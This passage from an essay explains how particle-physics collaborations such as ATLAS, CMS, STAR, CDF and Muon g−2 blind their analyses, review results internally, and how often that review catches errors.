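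In *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses*, Lyons (2016) credits Luis Alvarez with introducing the practice to particle physics. In 1981 a group at Stanford reported evidence of free quarks, although physicists have otherwise found quarks only inside larger particles. The group had measured the electric charge on small niobium balls, and 14 of its 39 measurements gave the fractional charge of a quark. It had decided which runs to accept and which corrections to apply while it could see the resulting charge. Alvarez suggested that the computer hide each charge by adding a random number to it until the group had made those decisions. The group published no further results on free quarks. This does not prove that bias produced the original result, but no other experiment has confirmed free quarks.

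BaBar made blinding part of internal review. Its members had reservations at first, but blinding was standard there by 2003, according to Roodman. A team often presented its analysis while the result was still hidden and made any changes its colleagues asked for. It unblinded the result once either a wider analysis group or an internal review committee was satisfied.

### What reviewers want to see first

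The clearest published checklist for unblinding comes from cosmology. *Dark Energy Survey Year 1 Results* (2020) reports an analysis of galaxy clusters in which the software randomly shifted the cosmological parameters before storing them. The team first had to run its analysis on simulated surveys and get the results approved by internal reviewers and several working groups. It then had to present its measurements, its choices, the simulated analyses and the blinding plan to three internal reviewers, who "must explicitly agree that the analysis is ready to unblind". The team acknowledged that it could not call the analysis fully blind, because earlier papers had already revealed some of the data it used.

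The simulated surveys served the same purpose as the Asimov dataset, the artificial data that ATLAS fitted in its search as the last step before fitting the real data. If the statistical model works, this fit should return the signal strength used to create the artificial data, so an error in the model can show up before anyone knows the real answer.

Some experiments also require two teams to agree. Physicists at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland were measuring the neutron's electric dipole moment, a slight separation of positive and negative charge inside the neutron. *Data blinding for the nEDM experiment at PSI* (2019) explains how two teams, East and West, analysed the data behind two layers of secret offsets. On 23 October 2019 they removed the outer layer, so they could compare their results without seeing the true value. The results agreed, and on 28 November, after evaluating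 all the systematic effects, the teams removed the inner layer.

Then they ran the same code, with the same settings, on a copy of the data that had never contained an offset. The result differed from the blinded one by almost exactly the offset. This final step checked whether the blinding software had introduced errors.

### Permission at CMS and ATLAS

CMS explains its practice publicly in *Blinding and unblinding analyses* (2012). It has since revised the text, which now describes the Higgs discovery as a decade old. According to CMS, at least two independent teams usually carry out the steps of an analysis, and if they find similar results in the background region, the wider collaboration approves the analysis. Nobody opens the signal region until then, and the collaboration examines the result again before making it public.

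The phrase "the wider collaboration" does not specify who gives permission, however. The three-boson team got permission only after both its conveners and its ARC had questioned the method. Most likely, both have to be satisfied, but practice may vary between physics groups.

Yang's (2015) thesis, *Observation and Measurement of a Standard Model Higgs Boson-like Diphoton Resonance*, describes how her group searched for Higgs bosons decaying into two photons. Before unblinding, the group did not look at photon pairs in the 2012 data with a combined mass between 110 and 150 GeV. It obtained pre-approval about a week before unblinding by showing how each part of the analysis performed and what results it expected with and without a Higgs boson. After further review, the group got the "green light" to unblind on the afternoon of 14 June, but Yang does not say who gave it.

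Two teams with separate software worked through that night. They first compared their expected results and the number of events each had selected. Once these agreed, at around 3 a.m., they opened the signal region, and both saw an excess near 125 GeV. Yang presented it to the whole collaboration that afternoon, in a session called the "unblinding". In Preposterous Universe's *Unblinding the Higgs* (2013), the physicist Sean Carroll described the name as a slight exaggeration, since somebody must already have seen the plots to put them on the slides.

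The analysis was only partly blind. The group already knew of an excess of about 3σ near 125 GeV in the 2011 data, so it had a good idea where to look. On 15 June it also opened only the simpler of its two main types of analysis. It had postponed the more sensitive one, its main analysis, by a week while it waited for a new simulation sample to train the event classifier. The group therefore finished the main analysis knowing what the simpler one had found in much of the same data. Training on simulation left the group less room to favour a signal, but it still had some choices to make.

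The conference schedule also affected the timing. *A Brief History for the Search and Discovery of the Higgs Particle* (2014) attributes the June date to the major physics conference that followed in July. A reviewer who wanted another month of checks would have had to argue for missing the conference.

Less information is public about ATLAS. CERN's *Experimental HEP Analyses*, an undated set of teaching slides on how ATLAS works, includes permission to unblind in the approval procedure but does not identify who gives it. According to the slides, the Physics Coordinators make high-level decisions on analysis approval. The Editorial Board, which reviews the analysis, is probably also involved. Its members can work from the internal note, which should contain enough detail to repeat the analysis, down to file names and software versions, according to the slides.

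### STAR's isobar collisions

STAR is a detector at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory near New York. In 2018 it recorded collisions between ruthenium nuclei and collisions between zirconium nuclei to look for the chiral magnetic effect. Theorists predict that a strong magnetic field can drive an electric current through the hot matter such collisions create, if that matter contains unequal numbers of left-handed and right-handed particles. (A particle's handedness describes how its spin is oriented relative to its motion.) The current would push positive and negative particles apart.

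Earlier searches had struggled because ordinary processes produce a similar charge separation. Physicists could address this by comparing collisions of ruthenium-96 with collisions of zirconium-96. The two nuclei are isobars, meaning they have the same total number of protons and neutrons, so physicists expected almost the same background from both. But ruthenium has 44 protons and zirconium has 40, so ruthenium collisions produce a stronger magnetic field. If the effect was real, ruthenium should show slightly more charge separation.

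The expected difference in the measured separation was about 3 per cent, assuming that background made up 80 per cent of that separation. *Methods for a blind analysis of isobar data* (Adam, Adamczyk and colleagues, 2019) estimated that STAR needed at least 1.2 billion usable collisions to establish such a difference at 5σ. STAR recorded 6.3 billion, half from each kind of collision. With a difference this small, even a minor correction that treated the two nuclei differently could create or remove the signal. The analysts also knew which nucleus was expected to show the larger separation.

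STAR decided to hide which nuclei had collided, because the usual methods of blinding were unsuitable. Randomly changing the particles' charges, for example, would have prevented analysts from correcting for the detector's different efficiency for positive and negative particles. Hiding the nuclei was easier because the accelerator switched frequently between the two kinds, so both kinds of collision took place under similar detector conditions. The STAR Council accepted the procedure in January 2018, before the collisions began.

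Some people had to see the real data. About 5 per cent of the collaboration could inspect it during the run to check that the detector was working, mostly in samples too small to show the effect. Calibration experts needed to know which nuclei were used to calibrate accurately, and a separate committee chose which periods of data were good enough to use. STAR barred all of these people from the blind analyses. Most experiments let calibration experts work on analyses too, though Junk and Lyons see some protection in the fact that calibration groups serve the whole collaboration.

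Its software then removed or disguised anything in the files that could identify the nuclei, including time stamps, run numbers and the hit rates of certain detectors. Only two experts, also barred from the blind analyses, knew the encrypted procedure for mixing and renumbering the data. *Status of CME Search Before Isobar Collisions and Methods of Blind Analysis* (2020) adds that a blinding committee, with no analysts on it, settled the details of disguising the data. Five groups from different institutions were to carry out the analysis.

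The analysts received the data in three releases:

| Release | What the files contained | What analysts could change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collisions of both kinds mixed together, in approximate time order | Everything: they tuned their code and then committed it to a repository |
| 2 | One kind of collision per file, with its identity disguised | Only corrections for individual 30-minute runs, and code that followed directly from them |
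| 3 | All the data, with full information | Nothing |

STAR also guarded against less obvious ways of identifying the nuclei. It randomly dropped about 10 per cent of the collisions from the first release, so that nobody could identify the nuclei from the detector's event counters. In the second release, each file held enough collisions to calculate the corrections but too few to reveal which nuclei had collided.

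Before each of the two unblinding steps, the analysts had to write up their procedures and hand over their code. A "godparent committee", a name also used at CDF, followed each analysis from early on and checked whether it was ready. The analysts then presented it to the conveners and the physics analysis coordinator. The analysts estimated the timetable, and management approved the dates. Management could delay a release to protect the quality of the results, but could not bring it forward unless every blind analysis was ready. Management also made the final decision if analysts disagreed about whether to proceed.

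After the final release, reviewers checked that the analysts had used the frozen code to produce their results. This check is simple when the code is in a repository, and it lets other people verify that the analysts kept their promise.

STAR rehearsed the whole procedure on collisions of gold nuclei before using it. Analysts ran the same code on the disguised and undisguised samples and got results that agreed within statistical differences.

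In 2021 STAR reported that it had found no sign of the chiral magnetic effect under the criteria it had set in advance. The data also showed that ruthenium and zirconium collisions produced slightly different numbers of particles, so the backgrounds were less alike than the plan had assumed. The procedure had stopped analysts from adjusting the criteria to suit the answer, but it could not ensure that the criteria were right. Physicists had to analyze the data further, with the results in view, to work out what the comparison meant.

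### A secret clock at Fermilab

The Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab gave the secret to people outside the collaboration. It measured the strength of the muon's magnetism by storing muons in a magnetic ring and timing how fast their spin direction rotated. An earlier experiment at Brookhaven had disagreed with the theoretical prediction, so everyone knew which two values a new measurement might support.

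The timing depended on a clock with a nominal frequency of 40 megahertz. Two people at Fermilab from outside the collaboration set it to a slightly different frequency and kept the true value secret, so every rotation rate the analysts calculated was off by the same unknown factor. The groups analysing the data also added secret offsets in software, which stopped them from comparing answers too early.

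The altered clock affected the data as the experiment recorded them, so the analysts had no correct version to look at. By contrast, a determined member of the team could probably find an offset in a fitting program. Altering the clock works only because a single number converts the blinded result into the real one, and a search with many signal regions has no such number.

The collaboration unblinded its first result in February 2021 and announced its final one in June 2025, with an uncertainty of 127 parts per billion. By then theorists had replaced their earlier prediction with one that agreed with the measurement. If the old prediction had influenced the analysts, they would have moved their result towards a number that theorists later abandoned.

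### Changes after unblinding

Lyons describes an "unwritten rule" that nobody changes an analysis between unblinding and publication, unless people would think it stupid not to. He imagines a search for dark matter in which every candidate event occurred at midnight between the first Saturday and Sunday of the month. No sensible physicist would publish those events as a discovery just to follow the rule against changing the analysis.

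Rules differ on what may be changed after the data are unblinded. The ATLAS teaching slides allow changes for a "strong reason", such as fixing a bug. Junk and Lyons call a procedure fully blind only if the collaboration agrees to accept the result without changing any step. STAR allowed its analysts to correct only "mistakes", which it defined as errors in arithmetic or unintended departures from the documented procedure. If they corrected one, they had to publish the original result as well and explain the change. STAR also ruled out preliminary results so that there would be only one official answer.

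STAR's definition leaves out a common type of problem. Suppose a team follows its approved method exactly, makes no arithmetic mistakes, and then discovers a background that nobody had considered. The result is wrong, and under the ATLAS wording the team could probably correct it. Under STAR's, it would have to publish the blind result and add a separate analysis, clearly labelled as not blind. STAR's approach is easier to trust because readers can see what changed, but it also requires the team to publish a number it no longer believes.

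Chekanov (2021), in *A note on blind technique for new physics searches in particle physics*, argues that many LHC searches are only partly blind. If a team opens its signal region and finds something extraordinary, neither it nor its colleagues will publish without extensive checks, which involve varying the selection and re-examining the uncertainties after seeing the signal. He also observes that physicists who are unsure of their systematic uncertainties sometimes enlarge them, which makes an unexpected discrepancy look smaller.

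His other objection concerns searches with very large amounts of data, such as those that look for a bump in the combined mass of two jets (sprays of particles from a quark or gluon). Theory predicts the background only to within a few per cent, but the data are precise enough to show deviations of less than a few parts in a thousand. A team therefore cannot establish in advance what the closed region should look like, and is likely to find some disagreement when it opens the region. Chekanov would let such teams look directly at the data, provided that they use standard selections developed by other groups, leave them unchanged and test any surprise thoroughly.

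Chekanov adds that no unexpected discovery beyond the Standard Model has come from traditional blinding in recent decades, and suspects that the technique slows discovery. This part of the argument is weak, because unblinded searches have not established such a discovery either, and there may have been nothing within reach to find. He also concedes that it is hard to count the false discoveries that blinding has prevented, because collaborations usually dismiss them without publishing.

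His point about later checks is harder to answer, because those checks are uneven. A surprising excess gets weeks of scrutiny, while a result that matches the prediction usually gets much less. Physicists are therefore more likely to find a mistake that creates a signal than one that hides a signal, and the bias towards expected answers that Roodman described can return after unblinding. Chekanov recommends that teams agree on the type of blinding before they start and describe it in the published paper. STAR similarly required every paper using its 2018 data to state whether the analysis had followed the approved blind procedure.

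## How separate are the reviewers from the analysts?

Reviewers at CMS and ATLAS do not belong to the team whose analysis they check, but they may come from the same institutes, they have access to the same data and software, and they sign the same paper. Their access lets them see almost everything the analysts saw, but these links also make it more likely that reviewers and analysts will overlook the same mistake.

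### People, institutes, data and interests

The strongest separation is that the reviewers and the analysts are different people. At CDF, according to Junk and Lyons, the review committee consisted of collaborators who had worked on similar topics but not on the result itself. Someone who did not write an analysis makes fewer assumptions about what it does, so they are more likely to notice a mistake. But the roles are separate only for that one analysis. Few people are experts in any given topic, so two physicists may well review each other's work within a few years, which gives both a reason to be lenient.

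Neither collaboration appears to have published a rule that reviewers must come from different institutes than the analysts. ATLAS asks institutes to suggest members for its Editorial Boards, according to ATLAS's *JENAS* (2020), its answers to a European working group on recognising individual physicists. With around 200 institutes to choose from, a small committee will often share no institute with the analysis team, but a large team may span half a dozen institutes, which makes overlap more likely. The Nebraska physicist who described the 2016 reviews for Fermilab wrote that members of a single research group carried out analyses and took part in reviews that summer, as well as recording data and validating the reconstruction software. Colleagues at one university may depend on each other for references and funding, so a reviewer could find it awkward to hold up a colleague's result.

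The collaborations deliberately give reviewers and analysts the same access to data. Large experiments share their reconstructed data among all members, whom ATLAS calls "equal shareholders of the data". A reviewer who doubts a plot can ask for another version of it or, in principle, make one. Blinding hides the decisive data to keep both analysts and reviewers from knowing the answer, but it does not make them independent of each other.

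The interests of reviewers and analysts are only partly separate. Analysts have the most to gain from a quick approval. ATLAS acknowledged in 2020 that its review could outlast a student's or postdoc's time in the collaboration, and it let students include unpublished results in their theses. Reviewers gain little from any one result, so delaying it does them little harm. But they share the analysts' interest in the experiment's reputation and in presenting results at a conference before the rival experiment does.

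The experts with the most independent interests work for rival collaborations, which do not see unfinished results. Even general statistical advice comes from inside the collaboration. A large collaboration may have its own statistics committee, ideally with six or more experts, but according to Junk and Lyons, rivals do not form joint ones. This is partly because members suspect that their competitors would like them to state larger uncertainties, which would make their results look less reliable. Rivals usually review results only as journal referees. Junk and Lyons value this late check because a collaboration that has repeated the same arguments to itself for months can fall into "group-think".

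### Reading an analysis and repeating it

Reviewers mostly read the documents and ask questions. This works well for finding a gap in the reasoning, a missing uncertainty or a strange feature in a plot, but much less well for finding code that doesn't do what the analysis note describes. If a note describes an energy correction properly but the program skips it in a tenth of the events, the reviewers will find the error only if it visibly distorts a plot. A second team with its own code would probably select slightly different events, and could trace the difference to the missing correction.

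CMS usually has at least two independent teams, but neither CMS nor ATLAS appears to have a public rule that every result needs a second analysis. Experiments built around a single number or question, such as the Swiss neutron experiment and STAR's isobar study, had plans for several teams from the start. Staffing probably explains much of the difference, since a complete second analysis for every CMS paper would take nearly twice as many analysts.

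Collaborations also duplicate work when they combine their data with a rival's. Members of each experiment usually do the combination with their own methods and compare the results, which sometimes exposes mistakes in the files they exchanged.

A more routine repetition happens when a graduate student leaves and another takes over the analysis. The new student first tries to reproduce the old result with the same data and software. Any discrepancy points to a fairly simple flaw, such as a missing file or an undocumented step. A matching result proves less, because the same software will repeat any mistake it contains.

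If several teams train different classifiers on the same data, the collaboration could publish whichever analysis happens to give the lowest p-value. This is the same problem as choosing among 20 event selections after seeing the results. Junk and Lyons recommend choosing the analysis with the best expected sensitivity, regardless of what each one found. Teams that compare answers may also stop looking for mistakes once they agree. Hiding the true value, as the Swiss teams did, at least prevents them from settling on the answer everyone expected.

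Repeating an analysis is more informative with new data. An earlier CDF analysis had found an excess of unusual jets, nicknamed "superjets". Science 2.0's *Another anomaly bites the dust* describes how a group from Illinois found no excess in the experiment's next round of data. The physicists who had reported a separate bump in the masses of muon pairs searched for it again themselves and found nothing.

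A rival experiment can also check a result with a different detector. In 2011 CDF had a small excess of jet pairs at about 150 GeV. D0, the other large detector at the Tevatron, analysed its own data in the same way and found no excess, according to Science News' *No new particle from second detector*. A second team inside CDF could have tested the analysis code but would have relied on the same detector.

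### Calibration groups

Every analysis depends on knowing how the detector behaves, for example how often it misidentifies another particle as an electron. A team that measured this for itself could adjust the calibration, even unconsciously, until its result looked right, so large collaborations give the work to dedicated groups. One group might calibrate electron energies, and another the identification of jets from bottom quarks. Each group estimates the uncertainties of its own results. Colleagues then review those results, much as they review a physics analysis, before anyone can use them.

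Junk and Lyons argue that having a separate group handle calibration reduces bias, because that group has to provide calibrations for everyone, not just for one team hoping for a particular result. This safeguard works without anyone having to detect the bias, since the analysts never control the calibration. It is weaker where calibration experts also work on analyses, which most experiments allow.

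Central calibration can also spread a mistake. If the electron group sets the energy scale 1 per cent too high, every analysis that uses electrons shifts in the same direction, so a reviewer won't find the mistake by comparing two of them.

On the other hand, many users could notice the problem. Analysts often check that they can see a "standard candle", a well-known signal such as the Z boson, with the expected strength and properties. An energy scale that was 1 per cent too high would move the Z peak by about 1 per cent, which physicists would easily see. The check is less useful for electrons with much higher energies than those from a typical Z boson, because the calibration group has to extrapolate the scale to those energies.

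Automatic software tests have a similar limitation. When someone changes the reconstruction code, the tests compare its output with earlier results and warn the developers if anything differs. They are good at finding new mistakes, but they can miss an error that was there from the beginning because it affects both the old and new results.

### Shared blind spots

Reviewers and analysts also have similar training. Collaborations choose reviewers who know the topic, and people who know a topic tend to have learned the same methods and the same reasons for trusting them. ATLAS suggested in 2020 that approval can take longer when a team proposes an unusual technique, and that this may discourage innovation. If so, a familiar technique probably gets less scrutiny than an unfamiliar one, even when its assumptions do not suit the analysis.

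The table shows what various checkers have in common with the analysts.

| Checker | Data | Reconstruction and calibration | Theory and simulation | Signs the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC or Editorial Board | Same | Same | Same | Yes |
| Second team in the collaboration | Same | Usually the same | Usually the same | Yes |
| Rival experiment | Different | Different | Partly the same | No |
| Journal referee | Sees only what is published | Cannot test | Can judge from the paper | No |

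A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that each reviewer finds half of all errors, and that they succeed or fail independently. Four reviewers would then miss

(1 − 0.5)⁴ = 0.0625, or about 6 per cent of the errors.

Now suppose that 20 per cent of errors are invisible to all four, perhaps because they lie in a calibration that everyone trusts. Each reviewer can still find half of all errors by finding 62.5 per cent of the visible ones, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. If c is the invisible share, q is the chance that one reviewer finds a visible error and n is the number of reviewers, the share they all miss is

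c + (1 − c)(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375⁴ ≈ 0.216, or about 22 per cent.

Each reviewer is exactly as good as before, but the group misses more than three times as many errors. Adding reviewers soon stops helping:

| Reviewers | Errors missed if all are visible | Errors missed if 20% are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 31% |
| 4 | 6% | 22% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 20% |

A fifth reviewer helps much more if they don't share the other four's blind spots. One with the same blind spots would reduce the share of errors missed only from 21.6 to 20.6 per cent. One who independently found half of all errors, including those the others can't see, would reduce it to 10.8 per cent. The non-specialists who found the misleading interpretation in the three-boson paper had this kind of advantage over the ARC.

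Comparing what reviewers find does not reveal the problem either. Ecologists estimate a fish population by catching and marking some fish, then counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The same method can estimate the number of errors from the overlap between two reviewers' lists. Suppose an analysis contained 100 errors, 20 of which neither reviewer could see, and each reviewer found about 50 of the rest. About 31 errors would be on both lists, and the estimate would be 50 × 50 ÷ 31.25 = 80, which leaves out the 20 that neither could see. To detect those, someone would have to plant known errors or wait for another experiment to get a different result.

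The 20 per cent figure is only an illustration. Researchers have measured how far language models' errors overlap, but there seems to be no comparable public measurement for physicists in a collaboration. Real blind spots are also less absolute, since an error may be very hard to see but not impossible. Still, an extra round of review is worth less when the reviewers are less independent.

### What a shared author list does to responsibility

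Reviewers are also listed as authors alongside the analysts, which could make them either stricter or more careless. In 2011, CMS suggested that it makes them stricter, because people question colleagues hard when their own names are at stake. Nautilus' *Who Really Found the Higgs Boson* similarly describes how ATLAS makes almost all decisions through representative groups and by consensus, partly so that each physicist feels some ownership of the research.

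The opposite view is that when 3,000 people share responsibility, each has too little of it to affect their behaviour. AIP's *From Lone Genius to Wisdom of the Crowd* asks how far a whole collaboration is accountable for the mistakes of a few members. The author list does not help answer this, because it is alphabetical. Physicists cite the ATLAS paper on the Higgs discovery as "G. Aad, et al.", after Georges Aad, a relatively junior member at the time.

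The sociologist Knorr Cetina (1999) compared high-energy physics with molecular biology in *Epistemic Cultures*. The title of one section, "The Erasure of the Individual as an Epistemic Subject", refers to the idea that in a large experiment the collaboration, not any single physicist, knows the result. In *How Superorganisms Change*, an earlier article based on observations at CERN, she argued that collaborations depend more on trust than on supervision. Physicists who expect to work together for decades, on one experiment after another, try to be trustworthy. They also report constantly on their progress in meetings, emails and conversations over lunch, so problems in one part of the experiment become known elsewhere.

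This trust makes a huge experiment possible, but it also leaves some work unchecked. An analyst who uses a calibration from a trusted group has little reason to repeat it, and the analyst's reviewers have even less. Knorr-Cetina also observed that collaborations avoid choosing openly between alternatives. They discuss a problem until one option seems obvious, and the formal decision is then often "a ritual of approval". Her examples concern planning and equipment rather than the approval of results. If the same is true of approval talks, most of the checking happens in the weeks of questions beforehand.

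Accountability becomes difficult when nobody understands the whole analysis. A calibration expert can defend the energy scale and an analyst can defend the event selection, but perhaps no one can vouch for every step from the detector to the p-value. They also have different priorities, since an analyst whose contract is about to end wants to finish, while a calibration group wants one set of numbers that suits everybody. To explain a wrong result, the collaboration would need to know who made each choice and what they were trying to achieve.

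ATLAS keeps part of this record. Its internal notes describe what each analyst contributed, and a database lists the roles members have held. Outsiders cannot read the notes, and in 2020 ATLAS opposed publishing them, partly because it feared this would give analysts more recognition than the people who build and run the detector.

Both views of the shared name are probably right, but for different papers. A sensational claim puts every signatory's reputation at risk. With a routine paper that reports no new particle, each signatory has less to lose and can reasonably assume that someone else has checked it.

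### The paper that a third of CDF would not sign

In 2008 a large part of CDF refused to share responsibility for a result. *Study of multi-muon events produced in p-pbar collisions at sqrt(s)=1.96 TeV* (2008) described collisions in which muons seemed to originate outside the beam pipe, more than 1.5 centimetres from the beam. The analysts called these "ghost events". A significant fraction had features that CDF could not explain with its understanding of the detector, the trigger and the reconstruction software. Physics World's *Fermilab ‘ghosts’ hint at new particles* (2008) reported about 300,000 such events, of which about 70,000 contained more muons than expected.

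Almost a third of CDF's roughly 600 members, including some entire university groups, left their names off the paper. Physics Today's *At Tevatron, spectral particles spook Fermilab physicists* (2008), citing *Nature*, also gave the proportion as about one-third. Many who withheld their names thought publication was premature. The Oxford group wanted to wait for independent studies of possible backgrounds, which were already under way inside CDF. Mark Lancaster of University College London, who also removed his name, called the effect "very interesting and statistically significant" but the analysis "a work in progress".

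The analysts showed CDF a draft of the paper in July, and over the following months reviewers made them remove some of their suggestions about what the events might be. The review did not control what members published on their own. Shortly after CDF released the paper, the analysis leader, Paolo Giromini, and six others posted a separate article proposing three new particles.

Giromini said that the team had done every check it could think of. The team could explain any single feature of the events by stretching the uncertainty on the detector's response, but it could not explain the combination of features. There were too many events for chance to be a serious explanation. The disagreement was about whether CDF understood its own detector, which the analysts and all their reviewers depended on.

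D0 could test the result with a different detector. *Search for Excess Dimuon Production in the Radial Region* (2009) reported 712 events with a muon produced between 1.6 and about 10 centimetres from the beam, with a statistical uncertainty of 462 and a systematic uncertainty of 942. The combined uncertainty is about 1,050 events, so D0's result was consistent with zero.

The *European Physical Journal C* published the CDF paper in 2010 with an editor's comment and a reply from the physicists. Bethke, Aaltonen and colleagues explain in *Comments and Reply on "Study of multi-muon events"* (2010) that the journal may do this when authors and referees cannot settle a significant disagreement over a paper of exceptional interest. Readers could therefore see the objections as well as the result, whereas they cannot tell from an author list why a name is missing.

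CDF kept investigating the ghost events. *An additional study of multi-muon events produced in pp̄ collisions* (Aaltonen, Álvarez González and colleagues, 2011) cites a later CDF study that had a better estimate of the ordinary sources but still left 12,169 ± 1,319 ghost events with three or more muons unexplained. The 2011 paper then tested the suspicion that CDF had greatly underestimated how often other particles pass for muons in ordinary collisions. If it had, the angle between the two main muons should have followed the usual pattern, but the observed pattern was markedly different.

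No independent analysis confirmed a new particle. Science 2.0's *The Multimuon Analysis*, a CDF member's recollection, says that physicists eventually attributed the events to CDF's incomplete understanding of its muon signals. The dissenters were right to be cautious about a new particle, although neither they nor the analysts identified exactly what had gone wrong. By refusing to sign, the dissenters warned outsiders that many people who knew the detector were unconvinced. Junk and Lyons consider a refusal on this scale a strong signal of how far colleagues trust a result.

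## How often does internal review catch errors?

People outside the collaborations cannot tell how often internal review catches errors, because neither ATLAS nor CMS appears to have published a catch rate, the share of the errors present that a review finds. They also do not seem to have published how many review comments concern physics rather than wording, or how many analyses their reviewers have stopped. The public evidence is indirect. It is good evidence that reviewers catch serious mistakes as well as trivial ones, but it is not enough to estimate a percentage.

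The definition shows why a percentage is so hard to get:

catch rate = errors caught in review ÷ (errors caught in review + errors found later + errors never found)

Only the collaborations can count the errors caught in review, and they keep the records private. Brumfiel reports in *Leaks of Confidential Data Add New Challenge to Hunt for the Higgs* that in 2011 ATLAS prohibited its members from publicly distributing or discussing internal documents before formal publication. Junk and Lyons explain that a collaboration usually keeps a result confidential until it releases a preliminary version, which establishes that it had the result first. That reason no longer applies once a paper is out, so a collaboration could publish error totals for its old papers without helping a rival. CMS already has much of the data it would need in its members' comments on drafts, and CERN's own CMS team sorts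 the comments it submits by type.

Nobody can know exactly what share of errors internal review catches, because nobody can count the errors that were never found. The particle physicist Roger Barlow wrote in *Systematic Errors* (2002) that physicists can never prove an analysis perfect, although each successful check makes it more credible. Suppose that reviewers caught nine errors in a paper and a reader later found one more. Review caught 90 per cent of the errors if there were no others, but 60 per cent if five more remain hidden.

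A count of stopped analyses would also be hard to interpret. A team may give up because a student leaves or because the method is not sensitive enough, and neither is an error. It is unclear, too, which errors a review should get credit for. The CDF team that Conway described found a software bug in its own work while answering its godparents' questions, and without those questions it might not have gone back to the code.

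### Testimony from inside

Junk and Lyons write that internal review often catches forgotten calibration factors and selections that were changed after analysts had looked at the data. At CDF, they report, working groups "frequently" pointed out flaws in an analysis's logic, data handling and documentation. When the whole collaboration read the draft, it could find further flaws, some of them tiny. Journal referees sometimes found problems that thousands of authors had missed.

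This account suggests that most errors are caught early, but that does not mean the early reviewers are better. Suppose an analysis starts with 80 errors and each of three stages finds half of those it receives. The stages find 40, 20 and 10 errors, and 10 remain. The last stage finds the fewest errors because it receives the fewest, although its reviewers are as good as the others.

"Often" and "frequently" also don't give a rate, and people can only remember errors that someone found, such as a missing calibration factor. Even so, testimony is the best public evidence that review corrects the physics as well as the writing. The remark about referees is also useful because, if a referee can find a problem using only the paper, the collaboration's reviewers had everything they needed to find it too.

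### Published corrections

A collaboration can issue an erratum when it discovers a mistake in a published paper. There seems to be no public count of errata or withdrawals by ATLAS and CMS, but individual errata show what kinds of mistake can get past internal review. Three ATLAS errata appear under the name of Georges Aad, as the collaboration's papers do.

In November 2025 Aad, Aakvaag and colleagues corrected two figures in a search for long-lived particles that the *Journal of High Energy Physics* had published a year earlier. The figures showed limits on a hypothetical particle produced together with a W or Z boson. Only some W and Z bosons decay into electrons or muons, and the team had not factored out that fraction. The following month Aad, Abbott and colleagues (2025) corrected a plot in a 2023 search for pairs of photons, where the values on one axis were too low by a factor of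 10. The mistake had been in print for more than two years. Aad, Abbott and colleagues (2021) made a cosmetic correction, replacing a figure still labelled "internal", which gave a misleading impression of its credibility.

All three mistakes were in the presentation of results, and all three papers had presumably been through two circulations, the final signatures and a journal's referees. Theorists use published limits to test their own models, so somebody is likely to notice a wrong axis eventually. A bug in the event selection is harder for outsiders to notice, because they rarely have the code. Errata therefore give a minimum for the number of errors that review missed, and they over-represent errors in presentation.

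Outsiders can learn more about error rates by checking results systematically than by waiting for complaints. For *An Updated Meta-Analysis of LHC Exotic Physics Results*, Sahin and Özcan (2026) read numbers from hundreds of plots and compared some of them with HEPData, a public archive where collaborations deposit such numbers. The comparison covered 94 plots from nine publications. For 77 of them, the archive had a complete table that matched the plot. For five, or about 5 per cent, it had numbers that could not be right, such as a 2σ band exactly as wide as the 1σ band. This is one of the few measured error rates for anything ATLAS and CMS publish. It applies only to the archived tables, which reviewers may check much less carefully than the paper, and it does not show how many errors reviewers had already removed.

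The record also depends on what counts as an error. *Comment on "Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results"* (2021), a reply to Junk and Lyons by a physicist at Nanjing Normal University, accepts that false discoveries at 5σ appear to be under control but calls lesser false alarms "rampant". Its example is the 750 GeV excess of 2015, which led physicists to spend a great deal of time on an effect that did not exist. This is a fair complaint about how the field reacts to weak signals, but such false alarms are a poor measure of internal review because an excess can be a chance fluctuation in an analysis that contains no mistakes.

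### The ATLAS note that leaked in 2011

Outsiders almost never see a claim before reviewers have worked on it. An exception occurred on 21 April 2011, when someone posted the abstract of an internal ATLAS note as a comment on the blog of Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University. Woit then devoted a post to it, *This Week's Rumor*. The note's four authors had looked at pairs of photons in 63.5 inverse picobarns of data and reported a 4σ signal at a mass of about 115 GeV. A Higgs boson of that mass would produce such a signal, but this one was about thirty times larger than the Standard Model predicted. The four authors called it "the first definitive observation of physics beyond the standard model".

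Any ATLAS member could circulate a note of this type without approval. Commenters on the blog who described themselves as ATLAS members said that no internal reviewer had checked this one. One of them said that an important analysis normally has a working group of around 30 people, with two or three studying each part, such as how to identify electrons. The group discusses every part before it writes a note, and a review board must approve the note before ATLAS makes it public. The commenter thought that a mistake was much more likely in a note that had skipped the group's work.

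The news soon reached the mainstream media. Brumfiel reported that many ATLAS physicists spent their Easter holiday scrutinising the claim. By 24 April one of them, Jonathan Butterworth, had said on British television that "some people have spent four nights without sleep and got rather overexcited".

ATLAS released its approved analysis on 8 May, 17 days after the leak. ATLAS's *Update of Background Studies in the Search for the Higgs Boson* (2011) reported 291 photon pairs in the new data, against an expected 301 ± 72. The uncertainty on the expected total was too large for this count to rule out a narrow signal, so the distribution of masses was a better test. A new particle would have appeared as extra events in about two neighbouring bins, and ATLAS saw no such excess with its standard selection or the others it tried.

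The reviewed result did not confirm the leaked claim, but it also drew on more data. The approved analysis used 94 inverse picobarns from 2011, while the leaked note had used 26, so about half of the combined sample was new. According to Science 2.0, an earlier official plot had also shown a small upward fluctuation at 115 GeV, well within the expected background, and the added data turned it into a deficit. ATLAS would have had to publish a reviewed analysis of exactly the events in the leaked note to separate the effect of review from that of the new data.

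The episode does show that ATLAS kept a spectacular claim by a few members from becoming an official result, and answered it publicly within weeks. But hundreds of people had a strong reason to attack that claim, and journalists were waiting for the answer. A forgotten correction in a routine search gets far less attention.

### Do published results scatter as they should?

Another approach is to look at many papers together rather than at individual mistakes. If the teams' background estimates and uncertainties are right, and there are no new particles to find, the data should fall within 1σ of the prediction about 68 per cent of the time and within 2σ about 95 per cent of the time. If the data fall outside these ranges too often, teams are missing backgrounds or understating their uncertainties; if too rarely, the stated uncertainties are probably too large.

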